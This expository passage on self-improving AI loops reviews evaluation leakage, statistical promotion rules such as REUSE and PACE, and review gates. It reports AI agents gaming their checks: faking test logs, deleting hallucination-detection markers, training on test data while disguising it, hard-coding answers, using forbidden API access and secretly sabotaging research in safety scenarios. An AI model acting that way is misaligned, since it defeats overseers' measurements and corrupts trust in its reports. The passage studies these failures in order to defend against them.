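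An agent that writes no tests can still change a measurement if it can edit the code that produces that measurement. The Darwin Gödel Machine, the self-modifying coding agent mentioned earlier, did this. According to *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2026), the system raised its own score on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, from 20 to 50 per cent.

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that the agent sometimes wrote a log of tests it had never run. The false log stayed in its context, and the agent later treated the code as tested. The researchers added markers that would reveal invented tool use and asked the system to improve its score on that measure. Many of the resulting versions addressed the problem. Others deleted the markers, against explicit instructions, and one of these earned a perfect score because the detector could not flag invented tool use without them.

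The researchers discovered this by reading the lineage record of code changes. They could not have discovered it from the score, which is perfect whether the agent has been fixed or the detector has been disabled. The remedy is to generate the evidence outside the code that the agent edits, for instance by having the system that runs the tools keep the log.

Established benchmarks have had the same weakness. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites an exploit that scored 100 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any task. The official checker ran its tests inside an environment that the agent or its patch could modify, and accepted their output as reliable.

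### Agents that trained on the test

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied agents doing a larger part of AI development. Each agent had ten hours on one GPU to train a small base model (one without instruction training) for a particular benchmark. The study used four base models and seven benchmarks, covering mathematics, science, code, tool use, writing and health. The agents chose their own data and methods and could run the scoring script as they worked. They were not allowed to train on test data, change the script or submit a different model.

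The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2 per cent, while the official instruction-trained versions of the models it trained scored 51.1 per cent. The later conference version of *PostTrainBench* reports 27.9 per cent for the best agent. These agents date from late 2025 and early 2026, and current models are stronger. The untrained models scored 7.5 per cent, but adding worked examples to their prompts raised their score to 18.1 per cent, so much of the agents' gain may have come from teaching the models to answer in the right format.

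The agents sometimes won on narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma 3 4B to score 89 per cent on a test of calling software functions, compared with 67 per cent for Google's own version. The comparison favours the agent because it optimised for that one test and could check its score along the way, while Google was building a general-purpose model.

A separate coding agent, running on GPT-5.1 Codex, audited the code from each run. Runs that it flagged received the untrained model's score. In an extended evaluation, it raised 23 contamination flags across five agents, for four kinds of conduct:

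- Some agents loaded the test set and trained on it. MiniMax M2.5 repeated one set of science questions ten times, with a comment in its code saying that the purpose was to overfit.
- Others copied test questions into scripts as "synthetic" examples. Claude Opus 4.6 once renamed the functions in such questions but left the logic unchanged.
- Others studied which test items the model failed and generated training data for exactly those failures.
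- Claude Opus 4.6 also used a public dataset that contained problems derived from the test.

Many development loops are designed to generate data for observed failures. Doing so was a violation here because the failures came from the same items that determined the final score, the kind of reuse that Kim and Park warn against.

Some violations look like mistakes. The function-calling benchmark stores its test questions in a subset labelled "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often used it as training data. In another run, the same agent noted that it was not allowed to use OpenAI's API to generate data. About four and a half hours later, after several failed attempts at training, it used the API to do so. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of its context by then. The agent had access to the API only because the scoring script needed a key. Running the script on a separate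 machine that held the key would have prevented the violation, whether or not the rule was still in the agent's context.

Claude Opus 4.6, the highest-scoring agent, also had the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents find more ways around the rules. Their results give only weak support for this, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags. The auditor may also have missed violations or flagged innocent runs, and the paper gives no measured error rate for it.

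### Tests written by another model

If a loop has no tests, a model other than the proposer can write them before any candidate exists. Zhang, Bai and colleagues tested how well this works on software repairs, customer-service tasks and command-line work. The model writing the test received the task and its starting files, but no solution or attempts. The researchers compared the test's verdicts on prepared attempts with those of the benchmark's official checker, excluding official verdicts they found unreliable.

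They measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ measures how much two checkers agree beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. If they agree on 85 per cent of attempts and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, κ is (0.85 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.70. A missing verdict counted as wrong.

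Seven ordinary coding agents with the same underlying model wrote tests whose κ ranged from 0.16 to 0.73 on the customer-service tasks. Veritas, which gives the model extra guidance for writing tests, reached 0.79 on those tasks, 0.72 on software repairs and 0.47 on command-line tasks. The customer-service and repair tasks were also used to develop Veritas, so the lower command-line figure is a better guide to how it performs on new kinds of task.

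The generated tests mostly erred by rejecting correct work. On the command-line tasks, Veritas accepted only 45 per cent of the reference solutions. Official checkers more often erred by accepting incorrect work. Rejecting correct work can also push candidates in the wrong direction, although it seems the safer error in a loop. In one case, the test-writing model guessed the exact answer a solution should give, and its test rejected the correct solution. A loop that used this test would favour candidates that matched the guess.

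Veritas includes guidance that tests should check the database first and use the conversation only for what the database cannot show, because an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it. Without this guidance, one generated test accepted a customer-service run because the conversation contained a date of birth, although the database recorded no identity check.

Before using a generated test, a developer can check that it rejects the untouched starting files and then run it on a few solutions of known quality. No one yet knows whether generated tests that agree more closely with official checkers lead to better self-improvement. Zhang, Bai and colleagues have not yet run the tests inside a loop, and most of their prepared attempts were simple cases, such as a correct solution with one line removed.

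### Letting the verifier change

A fixed test can become outdated as the system improves, so some loops also update the test. But each new verifier, the program or model that checks the outputs, can inherit the errors of the one before. *Verifier–Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) limits this risk by requiring each new verifier to beat the current one on a fixed set of answer pairs. One answer in each pair is a copy of the other with a single deliberate flaw, such as a missing requirement, an unsupported claim or irrelevant material.

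The method ranks verifiers by their accuracy on the kind of flaw they detect worst. Suppose verifier A picks the better answer in 95, 95 and 50 per cent of pairs for three kinds of flaw, and verifier B in 80, 80 and 75 per cent. A has the higher average, but its accuracy on the third kind is no better than chance, so the method prefers B. A new verifier must also win more comparisons than it loses on pairs that were not used for selection, and must not be much worse than the previous verifier at detecting any kind of flaw.

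On one benchmark of open-ended requests, another model rated the system's answers above those of the unaided model 58.3 per cent of the time with an evolving verifier and 56.6 per cent with a fixed one. A difference of 1.7 points on a few hundred requests could be due to chance. The fixed pairs are also not fully independent of the verifier, because the model that proposes new verifiers helps determine which flaws the pairs contain. A flaw that this model does not detect may therefore be missing from both the verifier and its test. Xu and colleagues warn that an evolving verifier can reinforce its own errors.

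Veritas used a similar loop to improve its guidance for writing tests, but judged each edit by agreement with the official checkers. The loop kept only four edits in 32 rounds. Even a small set of outside verdicts is a better standard for a new verifier than pairs designed by the loop's own models.

### Safety tests that models generate

Automation lets a team test many more situations for safety than people could act out by hand. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used Petri, an open-source tool in which an auditing model plays out a simulated deployment with the model under test. One scenario, about sabotage of a research project, produced 240 transcripts from 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the project in 11 of 20 runs, which a test of single questions and answers would probably have missed.

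The measured rates of secret interference are much less reliable than the discovery that it happens. Lynch and colleagues refined the scenario mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a low rate for another model may only mean that nobody found the version that would provoke it. Each model had only 20 runs, so one that never secretly interfered in them could still have a true rate as high as 16 per cent (the upper end of the 95 per cent interval). That interval does not account for mistakes by the judge, GPT-5.5, which was also one of the models tested.

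A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be an evaluation. It interfered secretly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, but 20 runs are too few to show whether suspicion changed its behaviour. A model can suspect a test without writing that it does. The study does not measure how well rates of secret interference in such simulations predict behaviour in real use.

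Tests are also weaker when the model that generates them resembles the model being tested. Suppose a family of models recognises eight of ten ways in which a request can be dangerous. One member writes tests for those eight, and another refuses every request in them. The tested model gets a perfect safety score, although it would comply with requests that are dangerous in the other two ways. A thousand more tests from the same generator would mostly be variations on the same eight. Real incidents, tests by human specialists and generators from unrelated families are more likely to cover the other two.

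### A model that debugs its own evaluation

Laboratories have begun to disclose that their models work on the systems that evaluate them. Anthropic states in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 report on the model's abilities and safety, that it used the model extensively to debug the infrastructure for the model's own evaluations, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. The company acknowledges that a misaligned model could influence the measurements this way, and that hurried teams may accept code they do not fully understand.

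Anthropic did not consider the risk significant for this model. It argues that its current training is unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and that it found no evidence of them in Claude Opus 4.6. The second reason is partly circular if Anthropic looked for such goals using evaluations that the model had helped to repair. The argument also covers only deliberate interference. A model could make an evaluation unreliable by accident while repairing it, for example by making it fill in a default score whenever a result fails to load, as the program in Wahi's report did.

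A team can check such repairs by storing a fixed set of earlier outputs and scoring them with both the old and the new evaluation code. Because the outputs are the same, any change in a verdict must come from the repair. Someone who did not write the repair can then examine each changed verdict. The set should include known failures and a few impossible cases like PROCTOR's, to reveal code that has started to pass everything.

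## Telling a real improvement from a lucky score

Even with a sealed test, a loop can promote a candidate that is no better than the incumbent, because a limited number of tasks measures performance only roughly. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trace such false promotions to three sources: picking the best of several candidates, repeating this over many rounds, and basing later candidates on earlier results from the same tasks.

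### Picking the luckiest of several candidates

Suppose a loop scores 20 candidates on 400 tasks, and every candidate has a true pass rate of 50 per cent. The standard error of each score is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.025, or 2.5 points

The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. If the candidates' errors are independent, the highest-scoring one therefore appears about 4.7 points better than it is. Its expected score on 400 new tasks is 50 per cent again.

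Candidates scored on the same tasks usually pass and fail many of the same ones, which reduces the effect of luck. If any two candidates differ on only 10 per cent of the tasks, luck still gives the winner a margin of about 2.1 points, which is more than many real improvements.

In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call this the winner's curse and propose a way to correct for it when reporting a score after a search. Their method, SIREN, freezes a shortlist of candidates and repeatedly splits a separate pool of tasks in two. For each split, it uses one part to weight the candidates and the other to score them, then averages the results across splits. SIREN corrects the final reported score but not the promotions the loop made during the search.

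Real searches show the effect too. In *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents improve programs that predict the properties of drug-like molecules. The best of about 100 trials on the model's code beat the baseline by 4.1 per cent on validation data but by only 0.3 per cent on test data that the search had not used. In two other sets of tasks, with about 30 trials each, most or all of the gain carried over to the test data. The team could not have identified which gains were real from the validation scores alone.

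### Testing round after round

If a worthless candidate has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test, the chance that at least one of 14 such candidates passes is 51 per cent. A loop that tests one worthless candidate in each of 200 rounds would wrongly promote about ten.

Many loops use a much weaker rule and keep any change that raises the score. A candidate that is only as good as the current version will raise it almost half the time by chance. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested this rule on small Qwen2.5 models whose prompts another model rewrote. The loop judged each edit on 40 problems, and a separate set of 120 was used to audit the decisions. When the models' answers varied randomly and no large improvement was available, the loop adopted 13 to 21 edits per run. Between 72 and 100 per cent of those edits showed no gain in the audit, and the most fragile model lost 4.9 points.

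PACE replaces the rule with a bet on the candidate. It runs the candidate and the incumbent on the same problems and ignores those that both pass or both fail. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.5 when only the candidate passes and by 0.5 when only the incumbent does. The loop adopts the candidate if the stake reaches 20.

If the candidate is no better, the bet is at most fair, because the average of 1.5 and 0.5 is 1. The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the loop checks. Eight wins in a row are enough to reach 20 (1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6), but if the first bet is lost, it takes ten wins. In a second experiment, ZayxShawn hid one real improvement among noisy edits. PACE adopted only that improvement, while 30 to 42 per cent of the edits adopted under the simple rule were not real improvements.

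The 5 per cent limit in PACE applies to each candidate, not to the whole run, so 200 worthless candidates could still produce up to ten false promotions on average. The Bonferroni correction covers the whole run by dividing the 5 per cent by the number of planned tests. With 200 rounds of eight candidates each, the limit for each test is about 0.003 per cent. The team has to know the number of tests in advance, and a limit this strict rejects many real improvements.

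### Candidates adapted to earlier results

The Bonferroni correction also assumes that nobody used the evaluation tasks to design the candidates. A proposer that sees only the scores, and none of the tasks, can still break this assumption.

Suppose a proposer tries 160 changes, none of which has any effect on average over new tasks. About 25 of them will look better than the incumbent by at least one standard error. The proposer then combines these 25 into one candidate. If their measured effects add up, the candidate's apparent gain is at least 25 times the original standard error, while its own standard error is only √25, or 5, times the original. The worthless candidate therefore appears at least five standard errors better, and it passes even a Bonferroni correction for all 161 tests, which requires only about 3.4.

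A loop can do this without anyone intending to cheat, just by showing the proposer the highest-scoring past changes and asking for new ones based on them.

### How REUSE divides its error budget

Sun and colleagues propose REUSE, a method that lets a loop use one evaluation set throughout a run. The proposer sees which candidate the loop promoted, if any, but never sees a score. The sealed audit that Guo and colleagues tested withheld scores too, but REUSE also accounts for what the promotion decisions reveal.

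If past decisions are the only information the proposer receives about the evaluation tasks, its candidates depend on those tasks only through those decisions. The proposer can still freely use separate development data and random choices. The adaptive search can then be treated as a large but countable set of ordinary tests covering every possible history of decisions, and REUSE divides one error budget among them.

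With K candidates per round, each comparison in round t after p earlier promotions gets the budget:

δ = α × 1/(t(t + 1)) × 1/((p + 1)(p + 2)) / (C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ⁺¹)

Here α is the largest acceptable chance of even one false promotion in the whole run. C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to place p promotions among the earlier rounds. Kᵖ counts which candidate won each time, and one more factor of K covers the current candidates. The two fractions after α divide the budget among rounds and numbers of promotions. With α = 0.05 and K = 8, the budgets are:

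Round 1, no promotions: 0.05 × 1/2 × 1/2 / (1 × 8) ≈ 0.0016

Round 10, two promotions: 0.05 × 1/110 × 1/12 / (36 × 512) ≈ 0.000000002, or 2 in a billion

For pass-or-fail tasks, REUSE counts only those on which the candidate and the incumbent get different results. It then calculates the probability that flipping a fair coin for each of these tasks would give the candidate at least as many wins as it got. It assigns half of δ to this test and half to a lower bound on the size of the improvement.

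Suppose the two versions differ on 200 of 2,000 tasks. In round 1, the candidate must win at least 123 of the 200, a lead of 2.3 percentage points. In round 10, after two promotions, it must win at least 143, a lead of 4.3 points. The required lead less than doubles, although the budget is about 760,000 times smaller. Still, in round 10 the loop would usually reject a candidate that is truly 3 points better.

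On a small benchmark, it is much harder to tell a real improvement from a lucky score. If the two versions get different results on 40 of 400 tasks, the candidate must win 31 of those 40 in round 1, a lead of 5.5 percentage points, and 38 in round 10, a lead of 9 points.

A team can save most of the budget by screening candidates on development data and submitting only one at a time. K is then 1, and only rounds that use the evaluation set count towards t. The fourth submission after two promotions would get a budget of about 0.00007, roughly 34,000 times as much as in the round-10 example.

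### Two hundred rounds with one evaluation set

Sun and colleagues compared REUSE with other rules in loops of 200 rounds. In each round, a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, proposed up to eight changes to a program that predicts a forest's type of tree cover from data such as elevation and soil. They ran each rule 30 times with different random seeds. A promotion counted as false if it brought no gain on 50,000 examples withheld from every rule. The final gains are in percentage points of accuracy on those examples.

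| Promotion rule | False promotions, 2,000 evaluation examples | Final gain | False promotions, 10,000 evaluation examples | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of eight | 75 of 390 (19.2%) | 7.04 | 71 of 426 (16.7%) | 7.19 |
| Best of eight, building on a top-four version | 89 of 429 (20.7%) | 6.72 | 59 of 410 (14.4%) | 6.85 |
| 5% test for each candidate, as in PACE | 4 of 193 (2.1%) | 6.45 | 3 of 243 (1.2%) | 7.23 |
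| Bonferroni | 0 of 38 | 2.35 | 0 of 194 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 0 of 97 | 7.02 | 0 of 177 | 7.19 |

REUSE made no false promotions and ended with about the same accuracy as the best rules. With the smaller evaluation set, reviewers would have about three changes per run to examine instead of 13, which is the most obvious benefit. REUSE also gives a guaranteed minimum for the total improvement. With the smaller set, comparing the final version directly with the starting one guaranteed, on average, 3.1 of the 7.0 points gained.

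The false promotions did little damage in this experiment, since picking the best of eight reached the same final accuracy as REUSE. Each candidate could change at most two settings of a conventional machine-learning program, and the worst promotion under any rule lowered accuracy by 1.44 points. A false promotion that changes an agent's code or a language model's weights could do far more damage.

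The differences in the table also reflect screening, not just the statistical tests. REUSE screened its candidates on 20,000 development examples, ten times as many as in the smaller evaluation set. A variant that tested one candidate on the evaluation set in every round made no false promotions either, but it promoted only 30 candidates in 30 runs. When Sun and colleagues deliberately weakened the screening, REUSE rejected all nine submitted candidates that brought no gain, while a loop without the final test made six false promotions in ten runs. Screening therefore helped REUSE find improvements, and the final test prevented false promotions.

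The experiment recorded zero false promotions out of 274, but the true rate could still be about 1 per cent. It also used tabular classification, where labelled examples are plentiful and training takes little compute. Nobody has yet shown that REUSE finds enough improvements in loops that develop coding agents or language models, where a benchmark may have only a few hundred tasks.

### Why overfitting is often milder than the theory allows

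REUSE guards against the worst possible proposer, and ordinary research may be far from that. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) cites earlier work in which researchers built new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks. Models scored lower on the new sets, but most of the improvements made on the old ones carried over. A study of more than 100 machine-learning competitions also found little serious overfitting.

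Bertran and colleagues suggest that successful strategies are simple enough to describe in a few words, which leaves little room for details of the test set. To check this, they had an agent running on Claude Opus search for better models on eight machine-learning tasks, guided by validation scores. A second agent summarised each improved strategy in at most 32 tokens. A third rebuilt the model from only this summary and the training data. In 38 of 41 cases, the rebuilt model came within 5 per cent of the original validation score or beat it.

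They also replaced the validation scores with a single bit indicating whether the agent's latest model was the best so far. On all eight tasks, the agent did at least as well as with full scores. This result answers the objection that REUSE's proposer would have nothing to guide its search without scores, although REUSE's bit is less informative because it also rejects small improvements.

However, the same agents overfitted at 38 of 102 checkpoints when Bertran and colleagues told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. Overfitting here meant that the validation score was more than 10 per cent better than the score on held-out data. The researchers also let the agents read the validation examples and train on them, and made some validation sets smaller or noisier, cutting one from 5,000 images to 200. The result therefore shows that agents can overfit badly when they have access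 to the validation examples, but not how much overfitting an aggressive prompt would cause alone.

A reviewer can use the short summaries to check for overfitting. When a fresh agent tried to rebuild these models from summaries of up to 128 tokens, it failed to match the validation score at every one of the 38 overfitted checkpoints, but at only six of the other 64. The check can detect blatant overfitting but not a lucky lead of one or two points, which would fall within its 5 per cent tolerance.

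These results are compatible with the many false promotions that Sun and colleagues found. In their best-of-eight runs with 2,000 examples, almost a fifth of the promotions were false, but the evaluation set overstated the final improvement by only 0.43 points, which would look like mild overfitting in a study of final scores. The size of the test set also matters. Bertran and colleagues used at least 5,000 validation examples in their main classification experiments, while ZayxShawn's loop used 40 problems, which gives a standard error of 7.9 points at a pass rate of 50 per cent.

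### Two agents in the same loop

How much a loop overfits also depends on the agent proposing the changes. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) compares Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on the same task, with the same instructions and budget. Each agent had to write a program that identifies which verses of the Quran appear in an error-prone speech transcript and splits the transcript by verse. Each had three runs and kept changes that lowered an error score, which started at 2.0.

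In the first study, the loop measured error on the same 258 recordings that the agents were working on. Its failure reports included the correct answers, and no instruction forbade memorising them. Codex reached an average error of 0.007 and Claude Code 0.078. But Codex's final programs contained between 19 and 41 hard-coded verse numbers, while Claude Code's contained none, and one Codex program matched a particular garbled transcript to its answer. Claude Code also stopped after 12 or 13 experiments, when the gap between the agents was still much smaller.

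For the second study, the researchers held out 107 recordings, told both agents about the held-out set, removed the answers from the failure reports, and isolated the runs from one another. Codex no longer memorised verse numbers, but its two best runs still had an error of about 0.008 on the training recordings and about 0.08 on the held-out ones, so the training score understated the programs' error by a factor of about ten.

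Codex nevertheless did better at identifying and splitting verses in the held-out set, with an average error of 0.085 against 0.121. Someone who had dismissed Codex for memorising answers would have rejected the better method for this part of the task. Codex did worse on the full score because one run misclassified ordinary speech as recitation. The held-out set had only two recordings without recitation, so this mistake added 0.5 to the error.

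Three runs per agent on one task are not enough to establish how either agent usually behaves. The researchers also changed four things at once, so nobody can tell which of the changes stopped the memorising.

Information also reached the agents in unexpected ways. One Codex run read another agent's unfinished program through a shared version history, and Claude Code twice saved notes for future runs. The researchers discarded the contaminated attempts at the second study and repeated them. In a loop that uses REUSE, the guarantee would no longer hold if such material included evaluation results, because the proposer would have access to more than the history of decisions.

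### Why safety needs its own test

Statistical tests like these can show only that a change scores higher under the same scoring rule, on tasks from the same source. Wahi's loop deleted the tax rules, and that change would pass PACE, Bonferroni and REUSE if enough cases were wrongly labelled.

A certified gain can also disappear when the kind of task changes. In one of the collections Ning and colleagues studied, adding outside measurements to the training data improved the validation score by 2.2 per cent but lowered the test score by 1.9 per cent. They attribute this to differences between the added measurements and the test data.

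A change that improves an agent's ability can also reduce its safety, as when an agent's notes on successful repairs made it refuse fewer harmful requests. Sun and colleagues leave safety measures to future work. Until such methods exist, a team can test safety on separate tasks, allot it part of the 5 per cent error budget, such as half, and promote a candidate only if it passes both the ability and safety tests.

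The safety test must show that the refusal rate on harmful requests has not fallen by more than a set margin. Finding no statistically significant fall is not enough. Suppose the margin is 2 points, the two versions differ in whether they refuse on 4 per cent of harmful requests, and the measured refusal rate is unchanged. With 200 requests, the standard error is 1.4 points, so a one-sided 95 per cent bound cannot rule out a fall of up to 2.3 points, and the candidate fails. With 2,000 requests, the bound is 0.7 points and the candidate passes.

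Over a long run, the test has to be stricter. Half of the round-10 budget is about 1 in a billion, or six standard errors. With 2,000 requests, the bound is 2.7 points, so the candidate fails again, and the team would need roughly 3,600 requests to certify it. The loop should still report to the proposer only whether it promoted a candidate. If it also reports which of the two tests a candidate failed, the number of possible histories grows, and each comparison gets a smaller share of the budget.

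## Placing review gates and knowing what they can guarantee

A statistical test like REUSE covers one point in the loop, the promotion of a candidate. A fault can also enter earlier, in a batch of data, or cause harm later, when the promoted model generates training data for its successor. Developers therefore need review gates at several points, each of which holds a change until it passes a stated check.

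### Five places for a gate

| Gate | What it checks | Who decides | Evidence needed | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before data enters training | Origin, correctness, rare cases, leaked test questions | A program and a judge; a person reads a sample | Lineage record, the judge's measured blind-spot rate, results of the sample | The batch stays out of the pool |
| Before a change is applied | What the edit touches, and which permissions it needs | Fixed rules; a person if the edit loosens a rule | The full edit, its stated purpose, a trial run in an isolated copy | The loop discards the edit |
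| Before promotion | Real gain, and no large loss in any category or in safety | A program that the proposer cannot change | Sealed test, compared with the incumbent and with a fixed earlier version | The incumbent stays, and the proposer learns only of the rejection |
| Before release | Behaviour in the product, with its prompts, tools and memory | A named person | Tests that the search never used, safety tests, a limited trial | Users keep the last accepted version |
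| Before a model helps build its successor | Hidden traits, and what the model may write, score or edit | A named person who did not build the model | Tests with and without its usual prompts, control students | An earlier or unrelated model does the work |

Mistakes are generally harder to undo further down the table. Rejecting a batch wastes only the effort of generating it, but once a model has trained on a bad batch, someone has to retrain or repair the model. The last gate is the easiest to forget because it may not coincide with a release. A model that no customer uses can still write training data, score answers or edit code for its successor.

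At every gate, a check that crashes, times out or returns no readable answer should count as a failure. The loop in Wahi's report instead filled in a default score and promoted a broken prompt as a result.

A change is easier to review when its proposer has to state its purpose in advance. In *RegenHarness* (2026), a design for robot agents, each proposed change comes with a manifest that names the component to be changed, the logs that prompted the change, the intended effect, and the version to restore if the change fails. A change can be released only if it improves a target chosen beforehand and causes no regression on designated checks, and the updater has no permission to weaken this rule. A reviewer can then compare the predicted effect with the test results.

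### Why no automatic gate can be right about every change

A gate can mistakenly accept a change that is not an improvement or reject one that is. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no program can avoid both mistakes on every possible candidate. The proof assumes that the gate must always reach a decision, that candidates may run for any length of time, and that their behaviour may depend on the gate's decision.

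Suppose a perfect gate exists. The task is to print 1, and the current program prints 0. A proposer writes a candidate that runs the gate on its own code and then does the opposite of what the verdict implies. If the gate accepts the candidate, it prints 0, so the gate has accepted something no better than the current program. If the gate rejects the candidate, it prints 1, so the gate has rejected a real improvement. Either way the gate is wrong, so no perfect gate exists. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result, guarantees that a program can refer to its own code. Moser and colleagues also provide the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

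Randomness does not remove this limit. If a gate used coin flips and judged every candidate correctly at least two thirds of the time, another program could run through all the possible flips and take the majority verdict. That program would be a perfect gate that uses no randomness, which the proof rules out. Hiding the gate's code makes it harder to write the candidate that the gate misjudges, but that candidate still exists, and a proposer can learn to predict the gate from its verdicts. The same limit applies to a program that only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals whenever the list contains one.

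A gate can avoid accepting bad changes by rejecting everything, or avoid rejecting good ones by accepting everything. Requiring a proof of improvement, as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does, is more useful than rejecting everything, but such a gate must miss infinitely many real improvements. A team therefore has to decide which mistake is worse at each gate. Rejecting a good batch of generated data usually does little harm, so that gate can be strict. Rejecting a repair to a security flaw may do more harm than accepting an imperfect one.

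The theorem does not cover a gate that consults a person, because such a gate is not a program that always halts. The theorem therefore does not rule out a role for human judgement, but this is not evidence that people judge changes well.

### When every accepted step makes the system worse

The guarantees hold again if the gate limits both the running time and the number of candidates. It can then run every candidate up to the time limit and pick one that scores higher within that time. The self-referring candidate no longer works, because it would have to run the whole gate before answering, which takes longer than the time limit for one candidate.

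These guarantees cover only the score within the limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which that score rises every time while the true score falls. Suppose a benchmark has 20 tasks, and the first version solves all of them but always just after the time limit. Each update makes the system fast at one task and unable to do another:

| Version | Solved in time (measured score) | Solved too late | Not solved | True score |
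|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 1 | 18 | 1 | 19 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A gate that makes no mistakes about the measured score accepts all ten updates. By the end, the measured score has risen from 0 to 10 and the true score has halved.

Real loops already have time limits and finite lists of candidates, so a candidate that runs the gate inside itself is mostly a theoretical concern. The theorem also gives no estimate of how often a gate errs on ordinary candidates. But a milder form of the problem is realistic, because a proposer that can predict what a gate checks can pass without doing the task. Some versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine did this by deleting the markers that a detector relied on.

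The declining series is closer to everyday development because it requires only a benchmark with a limit on time, tokens or conversation length, which nearly every benchmark has, and no cunning from the proposer. Moser and colleagues suggest periodically repeating the evaluation with a larger limit. In the example, doubling the time limit at version 5 would show that the true score had dropped from 20 to 15. They leave open how fast such losses can grow if the proposer adapts to the schedule of these checks.

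### How small permitted losses add up

Gates usually tolerate a small fall in the score, because a rule that allowed none would reject many good changes over measurement noise. Suppose a rule lets each new version score up to 1 per cent below the incumbent. After 20 rounds the system can retain as little as

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.818

of its original score, a loss of 18 per cent, without any round having broken the rule. A score of 90 would have fallen to 73.6. If the rule compares every candidate with the original version instead, the score cannot fall below 89.1 however many rounds follow, apart from measurement error.

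Drug researchers call this kind of decline bio-creep. It can occur when each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last one. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They set a tolerance of 5 points each for sensitivity (the share of ill patients the software detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). Every proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating between the two. Each update was within the tolerance when compared with its predecessor, but every pair of updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. A policy that compared candidates only with the last approved version ended up with software that was clearly worse on both.

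If each candidate is compared only with the initial version, a system that has improved from 80 to 95 can fall all the way back to 80 and still be approved. In a second simulation, the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternately got worse and better for ten rounds at a time. The policy that used only this comparison followed these swings and did worst of the policies that tested anything. Feng and colleagues recommend policies that compare each candidate with every version approved so far.

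Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, extend the idea to loops that rewrite prompts, and check each category of task separately. Their gate requires a gain in the average score and compares each category with one of three references: the incumbent, the starting version, or the best level that category has reached. With the second or third reference, no category can fall below it by more than

η + 2ε

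where η is the tolerance and ε the largest measurement error. With a tolerance of 5 points and an error of at most 3, the limit is 11 points, whether the loop accepts two updates or 2,000. With the incumbent as the reference, the losses add up.

In simulated loops of 300 decisions, helping one category often harmed another. When the gate used the incumbent as its reference, at least one category fell more than 20 points below its starting level in 20 to 58 per cent of runs, depending on the type of problem. With either of the other two references, this happened in under 1 per cent of runs.

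Hamm and Zhang also had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rewrite its own prompt for six kinds of mathematical task. When the gate checked only average accuracy, a category fell by more than 20 points at some stage in 13 of 30 runs. In one of those runs, a single edit raised the average from 39 to 61 per cent but lowered accuracy in geometry from 29 to 8 per cent. All 13 losses had shrunk to less than 20 points by the final prompt, so testing only that prompt would have missed them, though users would have had the faulty prompts in the meantime. No category fell that far in the 30 runs where the gate compared edits with the starting version or the best level, or in the 15 where it compared them with the incumbent. However, the incumbent runs accepted only about four edits each, too few for small losses to accumulate.

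This protection slows the loop's improvement. In the same experiment, keeping every edit that raised the average gained 44 points, compared with 37 when the gate used the starting version and 34 when it used the best level. But a stricter gate does not always reduce performance. *SAGE* (2026) replaced the usual rule with a statistical gate and reports the highest final score in all 20 settings tested. On one mathematics benchmark, the regression rate fell from 36.5 per cent to zero.

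A reasonable compromise is to hold safety categories to the best level reached and the others to the starting level. Neither rule protects behaviour that no category measures. Hamm and Zhang give the example of an edit that removes one of several safeguards against the same failure. No score changes, so the gate accepts the edit.

### When two gates are worth little more than one

As with judges, a second gate helps only if it catches what the first one misses. Two gates that each miss 20 per cent of defects together miss 4 per cent if their misses are independent and 20 per cent if they coincide. For cases in between, with a miss rate m and a correlation φ between the misses, the share that gets past both is:

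m² + φm(1 − m)

Measurements on judge models suggest that φ is often far from zero. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. If two gates' misses were equally correlated, about 10 per cent of defects would get past both, two and a half times as many as if the misses were independent.

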